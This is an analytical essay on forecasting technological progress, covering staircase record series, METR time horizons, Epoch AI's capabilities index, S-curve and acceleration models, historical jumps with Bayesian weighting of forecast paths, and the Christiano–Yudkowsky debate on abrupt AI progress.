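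A series that tracks the best product to date also has to look like a staircase, because it changes only when a new product beats the record. Sood and colleagues list as a limitation the assumption that nothing improves between steps, and suggest that a later model could allow slow growth there. Yearly average costs have the opposite bias, because averaging spreads a sudden change over two years and makes progress look smoother.

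Following a single type of product also makes waits longer. LCD screens first passed older cathode-ray screens in resolution in 1996, fell behind for a few years, and took the lead for good in 2001. A series for the best screen of any kind would have kept rising if either type improved. The telecommunications trend may be smooth for the same reason, since the longest AI Impacts series includes every technology that carries messages.

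However, a series that combines technologies is not always smooth. NHGRI's series also covers a whole function, reading DNA, and better machines sharply changed its trend in 2008. A combined series stays smooth if a new technology starts out only slightly better than the old one and improves at a similar pace. Second-generation sequencing was already much cheaper than the old method when NHGRI began counting it, and its cost then fell much faster.

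The two models are also alike in that gains are permanent and each improvement starts from the new level. If steps come every year or so, as in magnetic storage, Step And Wait looks much like a random walk in yearly data. If they come every ten or twenty years, a forecast of no change will usually be right for the next year, but a forecast based on average growth will be better over several decades.

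## Has AI progress jumped or changed pace since 2024?

AI progress has both jumped and changed pace since 2024, and faster growth accounts for more of the gain than the jump. The data to December 2026 rule out a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. They also rule out a levelling-off that one analysis dated to mid-2025. It is unclear whether growth will stay at the new rate, speed up further or slow down. Nearly all the evidence comes from programming, mathematics and other tasks whose results a computer can check.

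### AlexNet and chess

AI Impacts looked for jumps in two older AI trends and found no discontinuity of ten years or more in either. One trend was image recognition, where a neural network called AlexNet made a famous advance in 2012. The researchers compared AlexNet's error rate with the previous two years of results from the same competition, then repeated the comparison using the logarithm and the inverse of the error rate. The other trend was the year-end rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018.

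AlexNet is weak evidence, because two years of results barely define a trend. A threshold of ten years' progress is too high for recent AI, as it was for hard disks. If a metric doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is a 145,000-fold gain. To meet that threshold, AI would have to jump from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person about seventy years of full-time work. It makes more sense to measure recent jumps in months of progress.

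### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks how long a task AI models can complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

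p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = e^x ÷ (1 + e^x)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the time horizon. β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

A model with a one-hour horizon fails half of the one-hour tasks. Horizons are much shorter if the model has to be more reliable. The longest horizon at 50% success was roughly 17 hours in April 2026, according to the website Globaia. At 80% success, it was about 4 hours in early 2026, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

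METR's first results, in March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. The best model then had a horizon of about an hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the task set, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The table gives the doubling times on both sets.

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
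|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time gets shorter down a column, which is evidence that growth sped up. But it also gets shorter across the last two rows, where the differences come from the tasks, the selection of models and, to a smaller extent, new testing software. The revision cut the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised the later GPT-5's by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the line steeper, even though the models haven't changed.

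*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) gives METR's latest doubling time as about 3.6 months (110 days). Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The tasks had changed again when the doubling time rose from 89 to 110 days, so the rise does not establish that progress slowed. Comparing single horizons is no better, because METR had flagged measurements above 16 hours as less reliable. Both measurements in the rise from 17 hours in April to 27 in November, which would imply a doubling time of more than ten months, are above that threshold.

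Long tasks are also hard to calibrate. In the January set, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. At the latest growth rate, the horizon would take over a year to grow from 5 hours to 66. Lee raises the possibility that the apparent acceleration was statistical noise.

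Noise is now unlikely to explain all of the speed-up. The horizon rose from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is 4.75 doublings in twenty months, or one every 4.2 months. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, it would have reached about seven hours. Changes in the tasks would have had to inflate the latest horizon almost fourfold to explain the difference.

### A break in Epoch AI's index

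The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader metric from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. It combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, and builds on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly every question and later models answer nearly all of them correctly. Ho and colleagues combine benchmarks so that models tested on different ones can be scored on a single scale. They also propose using that scale to detect accelerations in AI progress.

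The usual formula for such a scale gives a model's chance of answering a question as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from mid-2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five points equal one doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success, so steady growth on the index corresponds to exponential growth in task length.

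Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tests for a change in growth rate using 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025. It fits two straight lines that meet at a break to the 17 models that had set a record. Of 5,000 possible dates for the break, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared error. Growth was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards, which is 1.85 times as fast.

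Two trend lines fitted the data better than one, even after a penalty for the extra coefficients. In 2,000 random resamples of the data, two lines fitted better 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the penalty. The 90% range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the range for the break date was March 2023 to August 2024. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons put the break in October 2024, with a speed-up of only 1.4 times.

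This evidence is good but not overwhelming. The published scores imply an F statistic of about 10 for the break. That is above the 1% threshold of 6.63 for a known date, but below the 12.16 in Hansen's example, where the researcher searched for the date. Only six of the 17 record models came out before the break. The researchers also did not compare their two-line fit with a smooth curve.

The two lines in this model have to meet, so it also can't show a jump. Any sudden gain in 2024 would appear as a steeper second line.

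### Reasoning models as a single gain

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Developers train these models to work through a problem in writing before answering. If this training method was a single improvement, it should have produced a one-time jump in the level of AI capabilities, followed by growth at the old rate.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for a jump when it compared eight curves on four metrics: the capabilities index, METR's horizon, a mathematics index and WeirdML, a coding test. The curves included a single straight line, a line with a break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and several that steepen continuously. The researchers fitted each curve to the earlier data, used it to predict the following six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. This is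 a fairer test than comparing how well the curves match the data they were fitted to.

Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall on three of the four metrics. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML a single straight line did best, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect most breaks.

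In an Epoch AI update with data to 1 September 2026, the record for reasoning models rose by 14 points a year, against 6 for non-reasoning models. The reasoning line begins on 12 September 2024, 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

By 9 June 2026 the reasoning line was about 18 points above an extension of the old one. About a quarter of this lead came from the jump and the rest from faster growth. With the jump alone, the predicted score for that date would have been about 148 points. Claude Fable 5, released that day by the AI company Anthropic, scored 162.5. Epoch AI's prediction range for a new record extends only three to five points on either side of the trend, so a jump alone clearly doesn't explain the rise in the index.

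Reasoning models may not have caused all the faster growth, though. Epoch AI points out that developers also began using more computing power to generate answers, and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. These changes came within a few months of each other.

The speedup also seems to have begun before reasoning models were released. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the faster trend in METR's data seems to start in February or March 2024. That is about half a year before o1-preview, and several models without built-in reasoning lie on the faster trend. Epoch AI's scores show a similar pattern. The record for non-reasoning models barely moved between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then rose by 11 points in a year. The old rate of 6 points a year is therefore an average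 of one year with almost no growth and one with fast growth.

### Catching up after GPT-4

Another possible explanation is that growth in 2024 was partly a return to the long-run trend after the standstill in 2023. GPT-4 may have been far enough ahead that other models needed a year to match it. Similarly, jet cars in the 1960s made up for sixteen years without a new land speed record.

METR's original task set supports this for 2024 but not for the period since. GPT-4's horizon in March 2023 was 5.4 minutes. Doubling every seven months from there gives 54 minutes in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that month, had a measured horizon of 56 minutes, which put the best models back on the earlier trend.

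Models then rose above the line. It gives a little over two hours for November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4.8 hours on the original tasks, and about seven hours for November 2026, compared with METR's 27. The revised tasks lower GPT-4's horizon to 3.5 minutes, which would mean that models were already above the line by early 2025. On either task set, catching up to the line explains some of the fast growth in 2024 but not the growth that followed.

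### A curve about to flatten

Growth that looks exponential may be the early part of an S-curve, before the inflection point at which the curve starts to flatten. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data in February 2026 and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. The paper describes this as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not a rigorous forecast.

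The S-curve fitted the horizons much better than METR's exponential, with a typical error of about 5 minutes rather than 18. But Ge and colleagues chose the curve to minimise errors in minutes, which gives most weight to the newest models. A 20% error is about half an hour for a model with a 160-minute horizon, but only one minute for GPT-4. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives those two errors equal weight.

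An S-curve of this kind is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection. The longest horizons in mid-2025 were between one and a half and two hours, so the ceiling would be roughly three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded that in November 2025, although its uncertainty range included the ceiling. For Claude Opus 4.6, even the low end of the range was five hours. METR's latest figure of 27 hours is about seven times the ceiling, so there was no inflection in mid-2025.

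Ge and colleagues also proposed a more careful model, which multiplies two S-curves:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base curve represents general improvements in language models, and the reasoning curve represents gains from training models to reason. γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The researchers prove that a product of several such curves, with evenly spaced inflections, keeps growing rapidly until the last inflection and then flattens. A series of separate breakthroughs can therefore look like one smooth exponential. In the researchers' fit, the base curve inflects in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026.

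This model nearly matches METR's old trend until July 2026, when both give a horizon of about five hours. The reasoning curve is about halfway up by then, so the model levels off at about ten hours. METR's figure for November is nearly three times that. The new tasks could explain part of the difference, but the largest increase for any AI model in the January revision was 55%. The more careful forecast has therefore probably failed too.

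The argument behind it has not. If progress depends on a series of breakthroughs, it will slow when they stop. An S-curve with a much higher ceiling would also still fit. On such a curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the metric has already reached:

growth rate = r(1 − h/H)

Here r is the initial growth rate, h is the present horizon and H is the ceiling. If the ceiling were 270 hours, growth would be only 10% slower when the horizon reached 27 hours than at the start. METR's data are far too noisy to detect a slowdown that small.

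*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted a milder slowdown. It estimated that growth had risen from threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold, and would return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not begun by November 2026, though it could yet begin in 2027.

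### A curve that keeps accelerating

The opposite possibility is that the growth rate keeps rising. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, July 2025) proposed a way to detect this. The first derivative of a capability measure is the speed of progress, the second is the acceleration, and the third is how fast the acceleration is changing. Orban calls a sustained positive third derivative a jolt.

Orban tested the method only on simulated data, because suitable real series did not exist. It found between 85% and 95% of true jolts, depending on the noise, and gave false alarms in 5% to 15% of cases. These rates don't show whether AI progress has a jolt, because Orban chose the growth patterns in the simulations.

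A positive third derivative would not settle the question anyway. Ordinary exponential growth has one too, since every derivative of e^(kt) is positive when k is. Orban acknowledges that doubling times shrink only if the third derivative is large enough. Another of Orban's measures is more useful:

J = (C‴ × C) ÷ (C′ × C″)

This equals 1 for exponential growth and 3 for a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date, such as C = 1/(T − t). A value reliably above 1 would therefore be evidence of faster-than-exponential growth.

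Noise makes a third derivative hard to estimate. The calculation requires at least four readings and multiplies their random error by √20, or about 4.5. If each score on Epoch AI's index has a random error of one point, the result has an error of about 4.5 points, which is more than the index gains in three months.

Simpler comparisons give mixed results. In Epoch AI's tests on earlier data, several curves that steepen continuously also predicted well, so the researchers could not settle on one growth rate. In the September update, a straight line fits the reasoning models well. Any sign of further acceleration since October 2025 mostly disappears if the rate includes June to September 2026, when no model in the data beat Claude Fable 5. The rate was about 13 points a year before October 2025. Since then, it has been about 18 without those months and 13.5 with them.

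The best evidence for further acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and published its conclusions on 5 November 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic's scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. METR put the speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times. The data includes scores for three unreleased models that are better than any public one.

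Here too, it is hard to tell a jump from a change in growth rate. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, and no other change of pace. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast also fits the data well. A jump can therefore explain some of the doubling, but probably not all of it.

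The causes are also disputed. METR estimates that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, and it rejected additional computing power as the explanation. If that is right, growth could keep accelerating, because better models would speed up work on the next ones. But Naam writes that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

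Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the company called this evidence proprietary and said it could help competitors. The remaining evidence is a trend at one company, with about a year of data since the suspected break.

### Tasks that are harder to check

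Faster growth on these metrics may not extend to all of AI's abilities. The three metrics on which Epoch AI found acceleration lean heavily towards programming and mathematics. Developers can easily apply reinforcement learning in these fields because a computer can check the answers.

METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues still found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. There is no long series of measurements for such tasks, so nobody can tell whether the rate of improvement on them has changed.

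Naam compares the benchmarks with data on how staff at AI companies use the models. At 80% success, models completed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustment for flawed tasks, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from the capabilities index were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than expected from the benchmark trend. Five months is too short to establish a trend, and messy requests at a company are not a fixed set of tasks. Still, the growth rate that METR measures may be too high for forecasting everyday research work.

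### The forecasts that remain

Three paths for METR's metric still fit the data. The table extends each path from 27 hours in November 2026. The last row assumes that the growth rate doubles immediately, as a simple stand-in for continued acceleration.

| Path | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2027 | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the old rate | 7 months | 89 hours | 2 |
| Present rate continues | 3.6 months | 270 hours | 7 |
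| Growth rate doubles | 1.8 months | 2,700 hours | 69 |

The first two paths will be hard to tell apart for some time. In May 2027 they would reach about 49 and 86 hours, which differ by less than a factor of two, while the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 alone covered a factor of 13. METR will need several new models, and more long tasks with measured human times, before it can show which path AI is on.

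## What should a forecaster expect after a jump?

After a large jump, faster growth is more likely than usual but far from certain. Ten events in the AI Impacts collection caused large, robust jumps. Progress then sped up in four cases, continued at roughly the old rate in one, and stopped for years in five. Fast phases have typically lasted about a decade, so a forecast that extends one for much longer will probably be too high.

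### What followed the ten largest jumps

Grace inferred that a discontinuity makes further fast progress much more likely. One way to test this is to look at how the metric changed after each event made it jump. The table sorts the ten events by the first phase after the jump.

| Event | First phase afterwards | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Faster progress | Four taller pyramids in about 90 years |
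| First non-stop Atlantic flight | Faster progress | About thirty times the old yearly gain in knots until 1945 |
| Nuclear weapons | Faster progress | About a thousandfold gain by 1960 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | Faster progress | From 93 to 133 K in six years |
| George Washington Bridge | Old rate | Somewhat slower than before in per cent, faster in metres |
| Great Eastern | Standstill | No longer ship for 41 years |
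| First telegraph cable | Standstill | Eight years, then the second cable |
| Second telegraph cable | Standstill | About 30 years until a better cable |
| Paris Gun | Standstill | 24 years, then the V-2 rocket |
| R-7 missile | Standstill | No clear new record since 1957 |

*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) reports that by 1960 some nuclear devices released about a thousand times as much energy per unit of weight as the first bomb, which is growth of 58% a year. Conventional explosives had improved by only 20% in the century before 1945.

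Two of the standstills ended in another large jump, after 8 and 24 years. If those jumps count as further fast progress, Grace's inference holds in six cases out of ten instead of four.

Faster progress could also take a long time to appear. The speed record for crossing the Atlantic grew by about 1.5% a year in the 18 years after the first non-stop flight, hardly more than the 1.3% a year when ships held it. Most of the acceleration came after 1937. A forecaster checking in 1930 might reasonably have concluded that the flight had raised the record without changing its growth rate.

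Four in ten is still a high share, because a few decades chosen at random would rarely contain a sharp change in growth rate. Only 15 of the 38 trends had one at any point in their histories, many of which cover a century or more. The ten events therefore give some support to Grace's inference.

These ten events can't give a reliable probability. Four cases out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 12% to 74%, even if the events were independent and randomly chosen. But four of the ten come from records for crossing the Atlantic, including two cables in the same series, and AI Impacts' search method favoured jumps that led to something. For smaller and less clear jumps, the only firm figure is that at least one in six coincided with a change in growth rate.

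Progress after a jump usually matters more than the jump itself. In trends with at least one large, robust discontinuity, such jumps accounted for an average of 38% of total progress, according to AI Impacts. The other 62% came from smaller steps before and after them.

### Weighing three paths

Suppose a metric has grown by 5% a year and then jumps by 50%, from 1 to 1.5. Three simple paths from there lead to very different values.

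| Path | Weight | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off, until the old trend catches up after 8.3 years | 40% | 1.63 | 2.65 |
| Level jump, then 5% a year | 35% | 2.44 | 3.98 |
| Level jump and rate change, then 15% a year | 25% | 6.07 | 24.5 |
| Weighted average | | 3.02 | 8.6 |

The weights are a judgement, and another forecaster could defend different ones. I gave faster growth 25%. That is less than its share of the largest jumps, four in ten, because that list is probably biased, but more than its minimum share of all jumps, one in six. The rest is split fairly evenly, with slightly more for the one-off because standstills were so common. Each ten percentage points moved from the one-off to faster growth raises the ten-year average by 0.44.

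The average of 3.02 is a poor summary because none of the paths leads to a value near 3. The rate change has only a quarter of the weight but contributes half of the average, and its share rises to 71% after twenty years. Someone building a factory that would become obsolete if the metric reached 5 within ten years needs to know that the chance of this is 25%. If they saw only the average, they might wrongly conclude that the factory is safe.

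Later readings change the weights through Bayes' rule, which multiplies each path's weight by the probability of the reading on that path and then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. If readings scatter around the true path by about 10%, or 0.1 in natural logarithms, the multiplier is proportional to

exp[−(ln y − ln p)² ÷ (2 × 0.1²)]

where y is the reading and p is the value that the path predicts.

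Suppose the first reading, a year after the jump, is 1.725, exactly what growth of 15% predicts. The multipliers are 0.377 for the one-off, 0.661 for the level jump and 1 for the rate change. The weight on the rate change becomes

0.25 ÷ (0.40 × 0.377 + 0.35 × 0.661 + 0.25 × 1) = 0.40

The next table shows how quickly the weight on the correct path would rise if every yearly reading fell exactly on it.

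| True path | Before any reading | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off | 40% | 50% | 67% | 86% | 98% |
| Level jump | 35% | 40% | 58% | 82% | 97% |
| Level jump and rate change | 25% | 40% | 84% | over 99% | over 99% |

A forecaster learns very little from the first reading, but the second can change the forecast a lot. The average forecast for year ten rises from 3.0 to 5.5 after two readings on the fast path and falls to 1.9 after two readings with no improvement.

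Confirming a change in growth rate takes longer in real forecasts, because the new rate could be anything, not just 5% or 15%. It takes at least four or five yearly data points.

A record series may go years without a new reading, but a long wait is also evidence that the jump was a one-off. If a progressing trend produces new records at random, one every five years on average, the chance of no record in t years is e^(−t/5), which is 45% for four years and 20% for eight. On the one-off path, it is certain that no new record will appear in those eight years. If the probability of the one-off path starts at 40%, it rises to 60% after four years without a record and 77% after eight.

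### How long fast phases last

The fast path in the worked forecast assumes growth of 15% a year for as long as the forecast runs. Few of the cases examined so far support that assumption. Nine fast phases have fairly clear ends:

| Metric | Fast phase | Length in years |
|---|---|---|
| Land speed | 1964–65 | 1 |
| DNA sequencing cost | 2007–11 | 4 |
| Superconductors at normal pressure | 1987–93 | 6 |
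| Airspeed | 1956–65 | 9 |
| Hard-disk density | 1991–2003 | 12 |
| Laser intensity | 1960–75 | 15 |
| Building height | 1908–31 | 23 |
| Passengers across the Atlantic | 1919–74 | 55 |
| Pyramid height | about 2650–2560 BC | 90 |

The median fast phase lasts 12 years. If a fast phase has the same chance of ending each year, a new one has a 56% chance of lasting ten years and a 32% chance of lasting twenty. If growth then returns to 5% a year when the phase ends, the expected value after ten years is about 5.1, compared with 6.07 if fast growth continues throughout. After twenty years it is about 14, compared with 24.5. Allowing for an end to the fast phase makes a moderate difference to a ten-year forecast and a large one to a twenty-year forecast.

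Ordinary progress also stops. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) looks at eleven data series, including the fuel efficiency of tractors, the pulling power of locomotives and several records from the discontinuity project. It finds 23 periods of progress, which lasted 5 to 78 years and averaged 20, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 5 to 53 years and averaged 21. So these metrics were improving only about 55% of the time.

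If progress lasts 20 years on average and is equally likely to stop in any year, there is about a 40% chance that it will stop within ten years. None of the three paths in the worked forecast allows for a stop, so even the level-jump path may be too optimistic.

The researchers identified plateaus by eye, without a statistical test, and some of their dates are debatable. For example, they date the start of the superconductor plateau to 1988, although the normal-pressure record rose until 1993. Many of the periods are also cut off by the beginning or end of the data, so the true averages are probably longer. Tractor efficiency stopped improving in 1940 and had not started improving again when the data ended thirty years later.

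A fast phase can end abruptly. In the AI Impacts data, lasers raised the record for light intensity by a factor of about ten billion in 16 years, and then the record didn't change for 19 years. AI Impacts lists physical limits and the exhaustion of a basic design among the possible causes of plateaus. Progress can also stop for reasons unrelated to engineering. Cheap fuel may make efficient tractors less worthwhile, and several of the plateaus occurred during the Second World War, when research priorities changed.

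### Forecasts that extended a fast rate too far

*After Hard Drives* (Kryder and Kim, 2009) compared hard disks with 13 technologies that might replace them by 2020. It assumed that disk density would keep growing by about 40% a year. A drive with two 2.5-inch disks would then hold about 40 terabytes (TB) in 2020 and cost about $40. According to *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), a news report on the study, a typical drive in 2009 held half a terabyte and cost about $100. The projection therefore implied that the price per terabyte would fall from $200 to $1, or by 38% a year. The news report gives the projected capacity as more than 14 TB, which conflicts with the figure of about 40 TB in the paper's summary.

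The much faster growth of the early 2000s was over by 2009, although it may have made a forecast of 40% a year look cautious. At that rate, density would have risen from 500 billion bits per square inch in 2010 to more than 14 trillion by 2020, about ten times the actual figure. The best density in 2017 was only 1.3 trillion, according to StorageNewsletter's *Has HDD Areal Density Stalled?*, and Tom's Hardware reported in 2021 that density had been around 1.1 trillion for several years.

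Signs of the slowdown appeared early. Slides from IBM (2013) show no change in disk density over the previous two years. In 2014, 2.5-inch drives held about 500 GB per disk, according to The Register. The capacity of a two-disk drive would have had to grow fortyfold in six years, or by 85% a year, to reach the projected 40 TB by 2020.

*patting myself on back* (2017), a blog post about storage costs, says the fall in storage prices began to slow in 2010, before the October 2011 floods in Thailand that could easily be blamed for it. The floods destroyed 40% of the world's capacity to make disks, and prices rose sharply. By 2014 storage cost over seven times as much as it would have if the earlier trend had continued from 2010.

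Even so, the industry kept projecting fast growth. AIwire (2014) describes a roadmap in which a consortium of storage companies assumed density would grow by 30% a year until 2025. At that rate, density would have risen from a trillion bits per square inch in 2014 to over six trillion by 2021.

Kryder's correct forecast from the 1990s (also in a paper by Kryder, Messner and Carley) also assumed that a fast rate would continue, but it covered only a few years in the middle of a twelve-year fast phase. The 2009 forecast covered eleven years and began after that phase had ended.

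Extending an acceleration can go wrong even faster than extending a growth rate. In *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961), the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine plotted the top speed of human transport from walking to rockets. The line curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, so Stine extended it as a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It gave near-infinite speeds for crewed vehicles by 1982, which Stine thought might be too conservative. The same method implied that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces.

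Stine had noticed that each kind of vehicle improved quickly and then levelled off. The combined curve kept steepening only because a faster kind had always arrived in time. Stine did not know what would come after rockets, but took the curve as evidence that a breakthrough must be close. The hyperbola that fits Royal Navy tonnage failed in a similar way.

### Signs before a jump

A forecaster who waits for a jump before reconsidering a trend may miss earlier evidence. The most useful sign is a technology that is improving faster than the record holder but has not yet passed it. Grace thinks rockets were visibly improving for some time before they set records in both altitude and land speed. In such cases, a separate trend for each technology gives a better forecast than a single line through the records.

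When a challenger must meet another requirement before it can set the record, as in threshold entry, a forecaster can use its progress towards that requirement to estimate roughly when the jump will come. Suppose an aircraft needs a range of 1,600 miles and now has 100. If its range doubles every year, it will qualify in four years, but if its range doubles every two years, it will take eight. Suppose also that it now matches the record holder's speed, and that it gains 6 units of speed a year while the record holder gains 1. The record will then jump by 20 units if the aircraft qualifies after four years, or by 40 if it qualifies after eight. Because a delay makes the jump larger, a forecaster who is unsure of the date will also be unsure of the size.

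Rising investment can be a sign of a rate change. The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* says IBM held the growth of disk density to about 25% a year for decades, which protected its profits because it owned the patents. In the 1980s competitors began improving small disks much faster. In 1990 IBM set a target of 60% a year, and its rivals responded by spending more on research. Kryder guessed that the industry could double density's growth rate without quite doubling its research budget. If that is roughly right, research budgets and company targets would have been a better guide to density growth in the 1990s than the density record up to 1990.

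But more spending cannot remove a physical limit, and a government may keep its spending secret, as in the Manhattan Project. Spending is also easier to interpret in an industry where its relationship to progress has already been measured than in one pursuing a new idea.

Expert opinion seems to give less warning. Korzekwa found that experts usually disagreed about what would work until shortly before a major advance. Manhattan Project scientists gave widely varying estimates of the bomb's power, and some expected it to fail completely. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work. Disagreement among experts is therefore no reason to rule out a jump, but experts also disagree about many ideas that never succeed, so it is no reason to expect one either.

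Some growth rates change without a jump. Korzekwa reports that telecommunications performance, measured as data rate times distance, doubled every six years before optical fibre and every two years afterwards. AI Impacts found no discontinuity in that series. A forecaster watching only for jumps would have missed a threefold increase in the growth rate, although Korzekwa notes that a smoothly accelerating curve also fits the whole history.

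### Christiano and Yudkowsky on abrupt AI progress

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, researchers who have long worked on the risks of advanced AI, disagree about how well past trends can predict its development. Both expect AI to become far more capable than people. Christiano expects progress to accelerate in a way that forecasters can partly predict. Yudkowsky thinks the most important change could be abrupt, and that forecasters would see little sign of it in earlier trends.

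In a 2018 essay on the speed of AI development, Christiano predicted that world economic output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, so even this "slow" path would be a very large change in growth rate. Christiano mainly argues that because many developers compete to build useful AI, someone will probably have built a slightly worse system before anyone builds an extremely capable one, and people will already be using it. Developers are unlikely to leave large, easy improvements untried when they are worth so much money.

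The historical data somewhat support this argument, since jumps were less common in metrics close to the purpose of the work. Large, robust jumps were also rare, occurring at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year in the AI Impacts data.

Yudkowsky objects that smooth trends are much easier to find in hindsight. Before the event, a forecaster has to choose which metric will stay smooth and know what a given value will mean in practice. For instance, a steady fall in an AI model's prediction errors doesn't show when the model will be able to do original research. Yudkowsky also doubts that economic growth would give a warning, because AI could become dangerous before businesses had time to adopt it widely.

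Yudkowsky also argues from evolution. Human brains differ little from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have transformed the planet, so a modest change in the design of an AI system might also have enormous effects. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) replies that evolution was not selecting for the things humans are unusually good at, such as building technology. Developers do aim for useful abilities, so they would probably find the intermediate stages. AI Impacts adds that human success may owe much to language and shared knowledge, rather than to a leap in individual intelligence.

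If general intelligence depends on one simple, undiscovered idea, finding it could cause a real jump. AI Impacts considers this unlikely, because people have invented many simple things and few caused discontinuities. But such a jump is possible, since nuclear weapons caused one despite centuries of military demand for better explosives.

The researchers also disagree about what would happen once AI can improve itself. AI Impacts points out that if each advance slightly sped up the next, the growth rate would keep rising. That would not strictly be a discontinuity, although people might experience it as a jump if the rate rose fast enough. In 2018 AI Impacts knew of no strong reason to expect an unusually powerful feedback loop. The case for one is better now that METR attributes most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic to the company's use of its own AI, though others dispute that estimate.

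Christiano and Yudkowsky have made few forecasts that could settle the matter. In 2022, Christiano put the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This result is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view, since it was about twice as likely on his estimate. Progress in mathematics was faster than Christiano expected, but a gold medal is a single threshold, which AI could cross through either a jump or a few years of rapid growth.
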